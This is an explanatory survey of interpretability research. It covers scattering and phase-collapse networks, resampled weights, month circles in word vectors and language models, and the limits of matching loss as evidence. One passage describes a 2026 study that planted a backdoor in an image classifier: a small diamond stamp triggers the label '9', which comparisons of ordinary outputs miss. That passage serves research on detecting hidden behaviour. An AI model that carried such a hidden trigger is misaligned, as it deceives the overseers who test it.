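*Deep Network Classification by Scattering and Homotopy Dictionary Learning* (Zarka, Thiry and colleagues, 2019) compared the scattering transform with AlexNet, a well-known convolutional network from 2012. With the same type of final classifier as AlexNet, the scattering transform labelled 42.0% of ImageNet photographs correctly, against AlexNet's 56.5%. Adding a learned list of 2,048 patterns raised the scattering network's accuracy to 59.2%. At each position, the network described the scattering values as a combination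 of about 4% of these patterns.

The layers that chose the patterns followed a known algorithm, so the researchers could say what those layers computed. When they let training adjust an extra matrix in the algorithm, accuracy rose again, to 62.8%. But the layers no longer found the combination the algorithm was supposed to find, so the researchers' explanation no longer applied to the more accurate network.

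Zarka, Guth and Mallat (2020), in *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks*, spread the learning through the whole network by alternating fixed wavelets with learned matrices. At each position, an image network holds one number per filter, called a channel. The learned matrices mix the channels at a single position, so only the fixed wavelets combine neighbouring positions.

They also added thresholding steps, which set small values to zero and shrink the rest. They argued that the wavelets and ReLUs move the averages of different classes apart, while thresholding reduces the variation within each class. The table gives the percentage of test images labelled correctly. "Top-5" counts an answer as correct if the right one is among the network's five highest-scoring labels.

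| Network | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | ImageNet, top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattering transform and linear classifier | 72.3 | 27.0 | 45.9 |
| With learned mixing | 87.2 | 57.7 | 79.5 |
| With learned mixing and thresholding | 92.4 | 70.3 | 89.3 |
| ResNet | 91.2 | 69.8 | 89.1 |

The ResNet is a standard convolutional network, with 20 layers for CIFAR-10 and 18 for ImageNet. For comparison, a linear classifier on raw pixels gets 39.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

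The match on ImageNet shows that a classifier can reach ResNet-18's accuracy without learning any spatial filters. But the symmetries account for only part of that accuracy, since the fixed transform gets 27.0% and learning adds the other 43 points. The built network also contains much more than the symmetries. It has 31.2 million parameters, mostly in the mixing matrices, while ResNet-18 has 11.7 million. Zarka, Guth and Mallat describe understanding the learned matrices as a major open problem.

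ResNet-18 is also a fairly easy target. A 152-layer ResNet gets 94.1% on the top-5 measure, about five points more than either network.

### Removing phase or reducing strength

The 2020 network both removed phases and applied thresholds, so it was unclear which operation accounted for its accuracy. Many researchers had attributed the success of image networks to sparsity, in which thresholding leaves only a few large values. *Phase Collapse in Neural Networks* (Guth, Zarka and Mallat, 2021) tested this explanation against the one based on symmetry.

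They kept the fixed wavelets and the learned mixing matrices and changed only the function applied to each wavelet's output. One version kept the output's strength and discarded its phase, which they call phase collapse. The others kept the phase and reduced the strength.

In the earlier example, phase collapse turns (3, 4) into 5. Thresholding at 1 reduces the strength from 5 to 4, which gives (2.4, 3.2). After the quarter-cycle shift, phase collapse gives 5 again, but thresholding gives (3.2, −2.4). If a class contains the pattern at every possible position, the thresholded values average to zero whatever the pattern is, so they don't help a linear classifier tell that class from another.

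The researchers trained each version on CIFAR-10, with and without skip connections, which pass the original wavelet outputs to the next layer along with the changed ones:

| Function after each wavelet | Accuracy without skip connections | Accuracy with skip connections |
|---|---|---|
| Phase collapse | 88.3% | 92.3% |
| Thresholding | 63.3% | 77.5% |
| Hyperbolic tangent of the strength | 59.3% | 80.8% |
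| Sigmoid of the strength | 61.5% | 83.0% |
| Soft-sign of the strength | 60.1% | 80.5% |

Without skip connections, every network that kept the phase was less accurate than the plain scattering transform (72.3%), which has no learned mixing but does take absolute values. On ImageNet, the phase-collapse network with skip connections reached 69.9% accuracy with only 12 layers, compared with 69.8% for ResNet-18.

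This comparison is more informative than the match with ResNet. The networks have the same filters and the same kinds of learned matrices and classifier, so the large differences in accuracy must come from the function that differs between them. The thresholding version learned a threshold for every channel, whereas phase collapse has no parameters to learn, so a lack of parameters can't explain thresholding's poor results.

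Guth and colleagues also explained mathematically why repeated thresholding helps so little. They proved that a change of coordinates that makes wavelet values sparser also tends to make their phases more random. If the phases are completely random, further changes of coordinates can't make the values much sparser. Their calculations suggest the expected sum of the values' strengths can fall by at most about 11%. A second thresholding step can therefore remove little more, unless something else removes the phases first.

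Earlier networks based on sparsity performed well, but they also contained steps that changed the sign or phase. For example, the network by Zarka, Thiry and colleagues allowed only positive combinations of patterns. Guth and colleagues suggest that these steps, not the sparsity, made the networks accurate.

### What the comparison leaves open

Guth and colleagues conclude that phase collapse is necessary and sufficient for separating the classes. They give good evidence that it is sufficient to match the accuracy of a small ResNet, but their evidence that it is necessary is limited to the phase-preserving functions they tried. They report that the result also holds in other architectures, and they ran similar experiments on a standard ResNet-18.

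The skip connections also complicate the conclusion, because they restore the phases and raised ImageNet accuracy from 64.1% to 69.9%. Phase records where a feature is, which can help when position is informative, as with the sky, which is usually at the top of a photograph. A network evidently needs a way to discard phases, but it is more accurate if it can also keep some.

An ordinary ReLU network doesn't represent phase explicitly, but it can approximately remove it by using four ReLU units whose filters are copies of one filter, each a quarter of a cycle apart. If the wavelet outputs are (3, 4), the four filters give 3, 4, −3 and −4. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the results add up to 7. Shifting the image changes the individual values, but their sum stays between 5 and about 7.1. The first layers of trained networks contain filters that differ mainly in phase.

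This makes it plausible that ResNet-18 works by phase collapse, but equal accuracy can't establish it. Each network mislabels about 30% of images, so exactly one of them could be right on as many as 60%. Different designs can also reach the same accuracy, since the 2020 network matched ResNet-18 with thresholding and the phase-collapse network matched it with skip connections.

*The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations* (2026) compares how much phase and strength matter in four trained classifiers, including a ResNet-50 and a transformer. It alters the classifiers' internal signals while they process images, without retraining them.

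### Drawing new weights at random

The phase-collapse network still has millions of learned weights in its mixing matrices. Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023) asked in *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* how much of the information in such weights matters. They began by comparing networks of the same design trained from different random initial weights.

The individual units of two such networks don't match, even after reordering. But the researchers found that a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection, could bring one network's features close to the other's. Suppose one network represents two images as (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another represents them as (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). Rotating the first pair by about 53 degrees gives the second.

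They explain this by treating each unit as a random draw from a distribution that both networks share. The dot product of two images' features is an average over many random units. In a wide layer, the two networks' averages are nearly equal, just as two large opinion polls of the same population give similar results. If all the dot products are equal, so are the lengths and angles, and a rotation can map one set of features onto the other. For a single layer, they proved that making it 100 times wider makes the typical difference in the dot products at least ten times smaller.

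In networks trained on CIFAR-10, the mismatch that remained after rotation shrank in every layer as the networks got wider. In a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, it shrank in most layers, but in the last few it was still about as large as the features.

If units are random draws, a builder should be able to replace them with new draws. Guth and colleagues described each layer's distribution by its covariance, which records how much the weights vary and which of them tend to be large together. They then built a new network in five steps:

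1. Measure the covariance of each layer's weights in a trained network.
2. Draw new weights for the first layer from a normal distribution with the measured covariance.
3. Run the training images through both networks and find the rotation that best matches the new layer's features to the trained layer's.
4. Draw the next layer's weights with their measured covariance, and rotate them to fit the new features. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each later layer.
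5. Rotate the trained network's final classifier in the same way, or train a new classifier on the new features.

Without the rotations, each layer would expect its inputs in the coordinates of the trained network and receive them in different ones.

### How close the new networks came

On CIFAR-10, a trained scattering network with seven hidden layers, fixed wavelets and learned mixing matrices reached 92% accuracy at the largest width. The network with resampled weights reached 85% with the rotated classifier and 89% with a retrained one. Retraining the classifier recovered four of the seven lost percentage points, which suggests that the random layers had kept most of the useful information.

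As with loss recovered, the share of the trained network's improvement that the 85% network achieves depends on the baseline. Measured from guessing, which gets 10% on CIFAR-10, the share is about 91%. Most comparable methods whose features involve no training get less than 83%, and measured from 83%, the share is only about 22%, or 67% with a retrained classifier. Guth and colleagues also mention one untrained method that gets 90%, more than either version of the network. The result therefore shows that the measured covariances are sufficient for high accuracy, but not that a network needs them to reach 85%.

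Narrower networks lost more accuracy when the researchers replaced their weights. On ImageNet, the method was inadequate at the widths people use in practice. More complex tasks might need much wider networks, or units may specialise, as InceptionV1's curve detectors do, in ways that a normal distribution can't describe.

The method also depends on the fixed wavelets. If half of a layer's filters detect horizontal stripes and the other half detect vertical ones, filters drawn from a normal distribution with the same covariance would mostly blend the two. Fixed wavelets avoid this problem by supplying the spatial patterns, so the random weights only mix channels. The researchers suggest that a combination of several normal distributions might work for other networks.

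### What the covariances contain

The experiment shows that wide scattering networks don't need their particular trained weights to classify CIFAR-10 images well. Someone inspecting one unit of such a network would be studying one random draw, while the information that matters would be in the covariance. This conclusion doesn't carry over to the ImageNet networks, where the method failed.

The covariances still contain a lot of information. A layer with 128 inputs and 128 units has 16,384 weights, and its covariance has 8,256 separate numbers, about half as many. Guth and colleagues examined a 128-unit layer in one CIFAR-10 network and found that about 30 directions carried almost all the information relevant to accuracy, which would reduce the count to about 3,400.

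They also found that during training, the weights grew along a few directions, starting with the most important ones, while the units barely moved relative to one another. The researchers could therefore approximately recover a network's random starting weights from its trained ones by undoing this growth. This may explain why a normal distribution works here, since the starting weights came from one.

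Setting the covariances of the weights is a looser way to build in a symmetry than weight tying, which requires exact copies. Guth and colleagues proved that only the distribution of the weights needs to be symmetric, so that a detector and its rotated version are equally likely to be drawn. A network of finite width is then only approximately symmetric, but the error shrinks as the network gets wider.

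The built network doesn't explain why training chooses these covariances or what the important directions represent. Part of the answer lies in each layer's inputs. The directions in which they vary most are close to the most important directions of the layer's weights, and can be found without labels. The match is best in the early layers. In deeper layers, the labels have more influence on which directions the network uses, and the researchers had to measure those directions in a trained network.

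## Circles of months and days in word vectors and language models

Several language models represent the months of the year as points on a rough circle, in calendar order, and do the same for the days of the week. One explanation attributes the circles to a shift symmetry in text, meaning that how often two months appear together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. Researchers have tested this explanation by calculating the shape the symmetry implies and comparing it with the shape in trained models. They have also compared the performance of a simple word-vector model, whose vectors follow from a formula, with that of a trained one on standard tasks. Neither comparison measures a language model's loss.

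### Circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B

A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers, its hidden state, which every layer updates. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched the hidden states of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for concepts that take more than one direction to represent. They used sparse autoencoders to split the hidden states into simpler patterns, then grouped the patterns that pointed in similar directions. In GPT-2, one group contained the days of the week, another the months and a third the years of the 20th century, each in order around a circle. They also found circles of days and months in Mistral 7B.

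Two unrelated features can also look like one shape when plotted together, so the researchers scored each group on how hard it is to split into simpler parts. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th.

### A symmetry in word counts

The circles also appear in word vectors, which are much simpler than language models. A word vector is a fixed list of numbers for a word. Algorithms such as word2vec learn these lists only from which words appear near each other. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found the month circle in word vectors trained on Wikipedia, so they looked for its cause in the counts of word pairs.

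Let P_ij be the probability that words i and j appear together within a short stretch of text, and let P_i and P_j be the probabilities of the single words. The researchers put the following number in a table for every pair:

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½ (P_ij + P_i P_j))

The entry is 0 if the two words appear together as often as chance predicts, 1 if they do so three times as often, and −2 if they never do.

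A good set of word vectors has dot products close to these entries. The best set comes from the table's eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word, that changes only in size when multiplied by the table. The factor by which it changes is its eigenvalue, or strength. Each eigenvector supplies one coordinate of every word vector, multiplied by the square root of the eigenvector's strength. Vectors with 100 coordinates therefore use the 100 strongest eigenvectors.

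Number the months from 0 to 11. If an entry depends only on the interval between two months, then

M_(i+s, j+s) = M_ij

for every shift s, where the month numbers wrap around at 12. The eigenvectors of a table with this symmetry are sines and cosines, as in the networks for modular addition. In those networks the symmetry came from the task, whereas here it comes from the text.

### Twelve months, worked through

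Suppose the table has 1 for a month with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring months (including December and January) and 0 for all other pairs.

Multiplying the table by a wave whose value at month m is cos(2πkm/12) replaces each of the wave's values with itself plus half of each neighbour's value. For k = 1, January has the value 1, and December and February have 0.87, so January's new value is 1 + 0.43 + 0.43, about 1.87. March has the value 0.5, and its neighbours have 0.87 and 0, so its new value is about 0.93, which is also 1.87 times the old one. Every month's value is multiplied by the same factor, so the wave is an eigenvector. That factor is the wave's strength, and for any k it equals 1 + cos(2πk/12).

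| k | Strength | Directions | Where the months land |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | All at the same value |
| 1 | 1.87 | 2 | Around a circle once, 30° apart |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | Around a circle twice, so January and July coincide |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Around three times, at four points |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 | Around four times, at three points |
| 5 | 0.13 | 2 | Around five times, 150° apart |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | No contribution |

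The k = 0 direction shifts all the months equally, so it doesn't affect their arrangement, and researchers remove it by subtracting the average vector. The strongest remaining directions are the sine and cosine for k = 1, which form the circle. A three-dimensional plot adds one direction from the k = 2 pair. The coordinate along this direction rises and falls twice around the circle, bending it into a saddle shape that researchers call a "Pringle".

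The circle accounts for only 37% of the variation between months in this example, and the k = 2 pair for another 30%. A two-dimensional plot would show a perfect circle but leave out almost two-thirds of the variation. In real text, co-occurrence fades roughly exponentially with the interval instead of stopping after one month. If it fades slowly, the second pair has only about a quarter of the first pair's strength, so the circle is more prominent.

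Symmetry alone doesn't put the months in calendar order. If neighbouring months had an entry of −0.5 instead, the strengths would be 1 − cos(2πk/12). The strongest pair would be k = 5, which would place January and February 150° apart. The familiar circle also requires nearby months to appear together more often than distant ones.

### A word-vector model with an exact solution

The rule that turns the table into word vectors comes from earlier work by the same group. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) replaced word2vec's loss with a polynomial that closely approximates it when the vectors are small. With this loss, training has an exact solution, which gives the vectors during and after training from the statistics of the text alone. The 2026 study used this solution to calculate its Wikipedia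 vectors without gradient descent.

According to the 2025 paper, the simplified model's performance is "empirically very similar" to word2vec's on downstream tasks, which test how useful the finished vectors are. The similarity supports the claim that word2vec mainly learns the strongest directions in the co-occurrence table.

The calculation is not evidence for the shift symmetry, because the model doesn't assume one. It uses all of the more than 300 million separate entries in the 2026 study's table, which covers 25,000 words. The way those entries are defined also matters. The logarithm of P_ij / (P_i P_j) is nearly equal to M_ij for most purposes, but Karkada and colleagues note that fitting vectors to the logarithm by least squares gives poor results on downstream tasks. M_ij stays between −2 and 2, whereas the logarithm has no lower limit.

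### Predicted and actual shapes

To test the symmetry, Karkada and colleagues fitted an exponential curve to the months' co-occurrences in 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia. They calculated the shape this curve implies and plotted it beside the shapes from the word vectors and from the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. They call the agreement excellent. The theory predicted the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves, but usually not their absolute sizes. One reason is that the simple version of the theory assumes no eigenvector has a negative strength, while about half of those in the real table do.

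"May" was out of place in the word vectors because it is also a verb, so the researchers left it out when finding the main directions. It was also out of place in Gemma when the prompt was only the month's name. When the prompt began "The month of the year is", the distortion in the hidden states faded over successive layers.

Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, measured the match for months, using a smaller sample of 17 million words from Wikipedia. They first replaced each entry in the table with the average for all pairs of months the same distance apart, the same averaging used earlier for the four curve detectors. This reduced the table to seven numbers, one for each distance from zero to six months, which explained 87% of the variance in the original entries.

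They then compared the predicted vectors with the actual ones on the first two circles, after rotating each circle to fit. The average cosine similarity was 0.96, where 1 means two vectors point the same way. It was 0.35 with the months' names shuffled. Neighbouring months were typically 31° apart on the first circle and 66° apart on the second. The predicted angles were 30° and 60°.

Both studies calculated their "actual" word vectors from the co-occurrence table instead of training them by gradient descent. The 0.96 therefore measures how close the table is to having the symmetry, and the claim that trained vectors would look the same rests on the 2025 work. The plots for Gemma are more independent evidence, since Gemma's training never used the table.

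The symmetry account also covers sequences that don't wrap around. As it predicts, the years from 1700 to 2020 form an open curve in both the word vectors and Gemma. The curve from Wikipedia has kinks at the two world wars, where many articles about a few years break the symmetry. For US states, the theory uses distance on a map, and its predictions resemble the main directions in the word vectors and language models. In Gemma, however, the researchers skipped the strongest direction, which mostly separated states with two-token names, such as New York, from the others.

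### Deleting the months' co-occurrences

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle came only from how often months appear together by setting every month–month entry to zero, as if the months appeared together only by chance. They then calculated vectors with 1,000 coordinates. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and their dot products closely matched the original entries.

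The months' relations to other words still contained the missing information. "Ski" appears with "December" more than with "August", while "beach" appears more with "August". January and February have similar entries across many seasonal words, so they get similar vectors. A table of the 12 months and just ten seasonal words was enough to recover the order, but replacing the seasonal words with "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, was not.

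If the vectors had enough coordinates to reproduce the whole table, their dot products would reproduce the zeros. Vectors with 1,000 coordinates can keep only the strongest directions, which many seasonal words share. In a simplified model, Karkada and colleagues proved that the seasonal directions get stronger with the number of seasonal words. The deleted block always has 144 entries, so its effect becomes negligible.

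A shift symmetry among the months' own co-occurrences is enough to produce the circle, but the experiment shows that it isn't necessary. The more general cause is that the time of year affects how often many words appear. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* gives this more general explanation, attributing the circle to nearby months appearing in similar contexts.

### Chords and stars

Storan and colleagues proved that the same reasoning works for other groups. If every element of a group leaves the table unchanged, and exactly one element turns any given word into any other, the word vectors consist of entries from the matrices of the group's irreducible representations. Networks trained on group multiplication use the same matrices.

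The researchers tested this on the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. They considered two kinds of symmetry, moving every chord up by the same number of semitones and inversion, which also swaps major and minor chords. Averaging the co-occurrence table over the upward moves alone left 26 numbers, which explained 83.0% of the variance. Adding inversion left 19 numbers, which explained 82.2%. Adding a symmetry can never increase the variance explained, so a loss of less than one percentage point is good evidence that the table is nearly symmetric under inversion too. The predicted and actual chord vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.98.

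The match was weaker for stars and other objects in the sky, where the group consists of all rotations of a sphere. Vectors from four astronomy books, totaling 131,000 words, had an average similarity of 0.55 to the objects' true positions. Storan and colleagues say this is within the range they would expect from so little text.

### Whether models compute with the circles

Engels and colleagues gave three language models questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". The table shows how many the models answered correctly.

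| Model | Days, out of 49 | Months, out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Guessing would get about 7 and 12 right, so GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the task.

For the other two models, the researchers tested the circles by overwriting them. They found a plane in which the hidden states for the months lay close to a circle. To change April to July, for example, they placed the ideal point for July, (cos θ, sin θ), in that plane. They set the rest of the April token's hidden state to its average over all the questions, to remove any other trace of April. In the early layers, this changed the difference between the models' scores for the old and new answers almost as much as copying the entire hidden state from a question about July did.

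The model can therefore use the circle to identify the month in the question. Engels and colleagues conclude that the models use the circles to do modular addition, but the experiment doesn't show that they add by moving around the circle. A model could read "August" from the circle, convert it to 8 and do ordinary arithmetic.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B does this. Asked for the month six months after August, it first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. The researchers took the part of the layer 18 hidden state that carries the result and moved it from questions about months into ordinary addition problems. In over 60% of cases, the model then gave the expected sum, such as 14, or that sum plus a stray hundred, such as 114. It never named a month. Moving the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months made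 the model answer "February".

Layer 18 contains circles, but they repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers, which suits decimal arithmetic. The circle for the answer's month reliably appears only in layers 22 to 25, after the addition. The model's mistakes fit this account, since it had still computed the right sum in 63% of the tests where it gave the wrong month.

The findings are compatible if the model uses the month circle to store its input and output and the decimal circles to add. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, though, so Mistral 7B may work differently.

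The positions between the points on the circle may also represent nothing in the model. Engels and colleagues found that "very late on Monday" moves Monday's point towards Tuesday's. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) measured such shifts in Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times moved a day's point by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as much. Pushing the hidden state along the circle barely changed the model's prediction of the hour a train would depart, but an equally large push in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours.

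Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. This is consistent with the symmetry account, which predicts seven points, one for each word's vector. The continuous ring is a curve that researchers draw through those points.

### Replacing part of a language model

None of these studies built a language model, or a replacement part for one, from the co-occurrence symmetry and measured its loss on text. Engels and colleagues came closest, because they used a formula to generate the points they wrote into the hidden states. But they found the plane by fitting it to the trained model, left all the weights in place and judged the result by answer scores on a narrow set of questions.

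Feucht and colleagues came close in a different way, by reducing a layer to the part their explanation describes. They identified 28 of layer 18's hidden units, about 0.2%, that compute the decimal circles. Turning off all the others lowered accuracy on addition from 95% to 86%, while turning off only the 28 lowered it to 24%. But the 28 units kept their trained weights, so this tests which units matter, not whether someone could build them from the explanation.

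To test the predicted circles by their effect on loss, the builder could replace each month's input vector in a language model with the average of the 12 vectors plus that month's point on each circle, then measure the model's loss on text that mentions months. Giving all 12 months the same vector would give the baseline for loss recovered. Even if the circles captured the seasons perfectly, they probably wouldn't recover all the loss, because a vector that depends only on a month's place in the year can't encode that "May" is also a verb.

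## When a matching loss supports an explanation

Suppose someone built the month circles into a language model and its loss matched the original model's. The less likely this match would have been if the explanation were wrong, the more it would support the explanation.

Suppose a researcher initially gives an explanation a 50% chance of being right, and expects a network built from a correct explanation to match the trained network's loss 95% of the time. If a network built from a wrong explanation would match 90% of the time, a match raises the probability that the explanation is right to only 51%. If a network built from a wrong explanation would match only 10% of the time, a match raises that probability to 90%.

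### The same score from different mechanisms

A matching loss shows that a mechanism can produce that loss, but the trained network may use a different one. The clock and pizza algorithms both perform modular addition correctly, and networks that multiply matrices or count shared cosets can have exactly the same loss. A match also may not show what causes a property. For example, Kamb and Ganguli's formula predicts the same images whether locality comes from convolution or from the photographs.

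Two repairs to a language model show how little we can learn about mechanism from a score. In a November 2026 blog post, Takehi and colleagues at MIT described giving GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship language model, the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B to repair. Qwen3.5-0.8B is a small open model that often repeats itself until it reaches its length limit. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, then gave the same task to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Astra and Opus could each run the small model on at most 50 batches of practice problems.

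| Test | Astra's edit | Claude's edit |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 7.9% to 48.1% | 6.7% to 58.1% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.8% to 67.1% | 11.6% to 68.2% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% to 62.3% | 22.2% to 54.2% |

Astra traced the repetition to one direction that two middle layers write into the hidden state, and subtracted that direction. Claude changed only the end of the network. It rescaled the final values, which makes the choice of the next word more random, and the scores of "Wait" and of the marker that ends the model's reasoning. The GSM8K results are about one point apart, so someone who saw only those results would have no reason to suspect that the edits work differently.

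When Kundu tested the extra randomness on its own, it raised the MATH-500 score to about 21% and accounted for nearly all of the gain on IFEval. So the explanation that fits this edit's effect on one benchmark doesn't fit its effect on the other.

### What a symmetric output implies about the layers

Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) prove in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* that, under certain conditions, a network whose outputs are equivariant must be equivariant in every layer. When those conditions hold, the theorem narrows the possible explanations based on symmetry by ruling out mechanisms that produce a symmetric output from asymmetric layers.

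The proof changes the network's weights without changing its output. Suppose the network computes an equivariant function f, meaning that f(gx) = g f(x). The proof changes the first layer's weights so that the layer applies g to its input, and the last layer's weights so that the layer undoes g at the output. The new network computes g⁻¹f(gx), which equals f(x).

The main assumption is identifiability, which requires that two sets of weights with the same function differ only by a simple change to the hidden units, such as reordering them. The change to the first layer must therefore be equivalent to reordering its units, which means that transforming the input reorders their activations. The same argument applies to each later layer in turn, up to the output.

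The function tanh is a smooth S-shaped alternative to ReLU. A network with two tanh units could compute

f(x₁, x₂) = tanh(2x₁ − x₂) + tanh(2x₂ − x₁).

Swapping the inputs leaves the output unchanged and swaps the two hidden units. For tanh networks, the permitted changes to the hidden units are reordering and sign flips.

The theorem requires exact equivariance for every input, but trained networks usually have only approximate symmetries. It also applies only after unused hidden units are removed and duplicates are merged. For ordinary layers, the transformations of the input and output must be linear, as they are when a mirror flip rearranges an image's pixels.

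Mathematicians have proved identifiability for tanh, for a family of similar S-shaped functions, and for units that raise their input to a high enough power. For deep ReLU networks it remains an open problem. One obstacle is that ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x, so a pair of ReLU units can pass a value through unchanged. For example, a network can compute x₁ + x₂ as

ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − 2x₂) − ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(−x₂).

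Swapping the inputs doesn't change the output, but it turns x₁ + 2x₂ into 2x₁ + x₂, which none of the four units computes. No reordering or rescaling of the hidden units corresponds to this symmetry of the output.

GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU, has the same problem. Identifiability is also unproven for deep networks with softmax attention, and the theorem doesn't cover skip connections. The theorem therefore doesn't yet apply to InceptionV1 or ordinary language models.

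Shahverdi and colleagues illustrated the difference with small networks trained on CIFAR-10. During the second half of training, they penalised the networks for treating an image and its mirror image differently. When the first layer used tanh, its filters were mostly either symmetric or in mirrored pairs, some with reversed signs. When it used GELU, especially in a network trained to reproduce its input, many filters instead had a copy with the opposite sign, which lets values pass through unchanged.

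Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't specify how the symmetry acts on the hidden units. Suppose a network looks up sums mod p, with one hidden unit for each pair (a, b). Adding 1 to a moves the activity from the unit for (a, b) to the unit for (a + 1, b), so the layer is equivariant. A network that adds angles also has an equivariant hidden layer. Proving that a network's layers are equivariant therefore doesn't show whether it calculates sums or looks them up.

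### Rare inputs

Average loss can hide a missing mechanism. Suppose a trained language model has a mechanism that matters on 0.1% of inputs and lowers the loss by 5 nats on each. A built network that lacks only this mechanism has a mean loss just 0.005 nats higher. If the trained network's loss is 3 nats and guessing would give 11, the built network recovers more than 99.9% of the improvement over guessing.

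On the affected inputs, however, a difference of 5 nats makes the right answer about 148 times less probable. Where the trained network gives the right answer a probability of 90%, the built one gives it 0.6%. A small test may not include any of these inputs, and a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of missing them all.

Rare behaviour is sometimes trained into a network deliberately. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, trained a classifier on photographs of house numbers and gave it a backdoor, a hidden response to a special input. They stamped a small black diamond on some of the training images and labelled those images "9". Ordinary photographs don't have the diamond, so comparing outputs on them would not reveal the backdoor.

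A researcher can partly solve this by also reporting the loss on the inputs where the two networks differ most, and on inputs where the mechanism should matter, such as text about months for the month circles. But choosing the second kind requires some idea of what to look for, which nobody has for an unknown backdoor. Sharkey and colleagues' demanding definition of understanding a network includes being able to predict its behaviour even on arbitrary inputs.

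### Trainable parts can make up for a wrong explanation

If a builder sets some weights from an explanation and trains the rest, the trained weights may compensate for mistakes in the ones the builder set. Zhong and Andreas tested an extreme case in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024). They left a transformer's internal weights at their random starting values and trained only the layers that convert symbols into numbers and back. The network still learned to do modular arithmetic and decimal addition, and to check whether parentheses balance.

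Someone could therefore set a transformer's middle layers according to a false explanation of modular addition, train the embeddings, and get every answer right. This would appear to support the explanation, but a transformer with random weights in those layers can also get every answer right once its embeddings are trained.

Random weights can serve as a control. The builder replaces the part derived from the explanation with random numbers of similar size, then trains the remaining parts in the same way. Suppose guessing gives a loss of 2.30, the trained network reaches 0.30, the built network 0.31 and the random control 0.33. The built network recovers 99.5% of the trained network's improvement over guessing, but the control recovers 98.5%. If the control is the baseline instead, the built network recovers 0.02 out of 0.03, or 67%.

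The problem doesn't arise if no weights are trained. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (Bates, 2026) takes this approach for Turing machines, simple abstract computers that read and write symbols on a tape. Given a machine's rules, the software calculates every weight of a transformer that carries them out. For example, a ReLU unit with two incoming weights of 1 and a bias of −1 outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so it computes "and". Bates points out that the weights are interpretable because of how the software constructs them. Because the software starts from the explanation, a correct output confirms that the construction works but provides no evidence about a trained network.

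### A correct explanation can fail the test

A large loss gap is not always evidence against the explanation. *A Tale of Two Symmetries*, by Xie and Smidt, shows that requiring a network to be equivariant can create local minima where gradient descent can get stuck. At a local minimum, every small change to the permitted weights raises the loss, although a better solution exists elsewhere.

A small example shows how the constraint affects training. Suppose the correct function is |x₁ − x₂|, which stays the same when the inputs change places. A builder ties two ReLU units together as a swapped pair:

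f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ax₁ + bx₂) + ReLU(bx₁ + ax₂).

Setting a = 1 and b = −1 gives exactly the right function. But exchanging a and b only swaps the two hidden units, so it doesn't affect the loss. If a and b start out equal, gradient descent changes both by the same amount at every step, so they stay equal. The network's output then depends only on x₁ + x₂, and the network can never learn the difference between the inputs.

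Random initialization would almost never make a and b exactly equal. Xie and Smidt prove that in some networks, similar hidden symmetries can prevent training from reaching the best solution. They found that removing the constraint sometimes solved the problem, and the resulting weights were still equivariant but used a different arrangement of the hidden units.

The builder can also choose the wrong arrangement at the start. In the example, someone might require the swap to leave each hidden unit unchanged. That forces a = b, so the network can't compute |x₁ − x₂| no matter how well the training works. The function is symmetric, as claimed, but the builder wrongly assumed that each hidden unit must be symmetric too.

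To find the cause of a high loss, a builder can start from the averaged weights of the trained network instead of random ones. If the loss becomes low from the averaged weights but not from random ones, the problem is in the training. If the loss stays high from every start, the builder can try other arrangements of the hidden units before rejecting the symmetry.

### Language models that write weights

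Until recently, building a working network by hand took a lot of expertise, which limited how many explanations people could test. Language models have made it easier. In Takehi and colleagues' experiments, Astra also wrote the 20,486 weights of a network that plays a simplified version of the video game Breakout. Astra had the game's rules and source code but couldn't run code or train the network, and it wrote all the weights in a single reply.

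The network scored 517, compared with 25 for a network of the same design trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts weights according to the score. Other researchers have reported far higher scores from the same training method with better tuning, so the trained network was probably a weak baseline.

In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment at the Alan Turing Institute. Astra's networks scored 514, 550 and 307 in three attempts. To check that Astra wasn't reproducing a network from its training data, the researchers invented two versions of Breakout, one with left and right swapped and one with the board upside down. Astra's standard network scored 0.5 and 0.0 on these, but the networks it wrote for them averaged 515.

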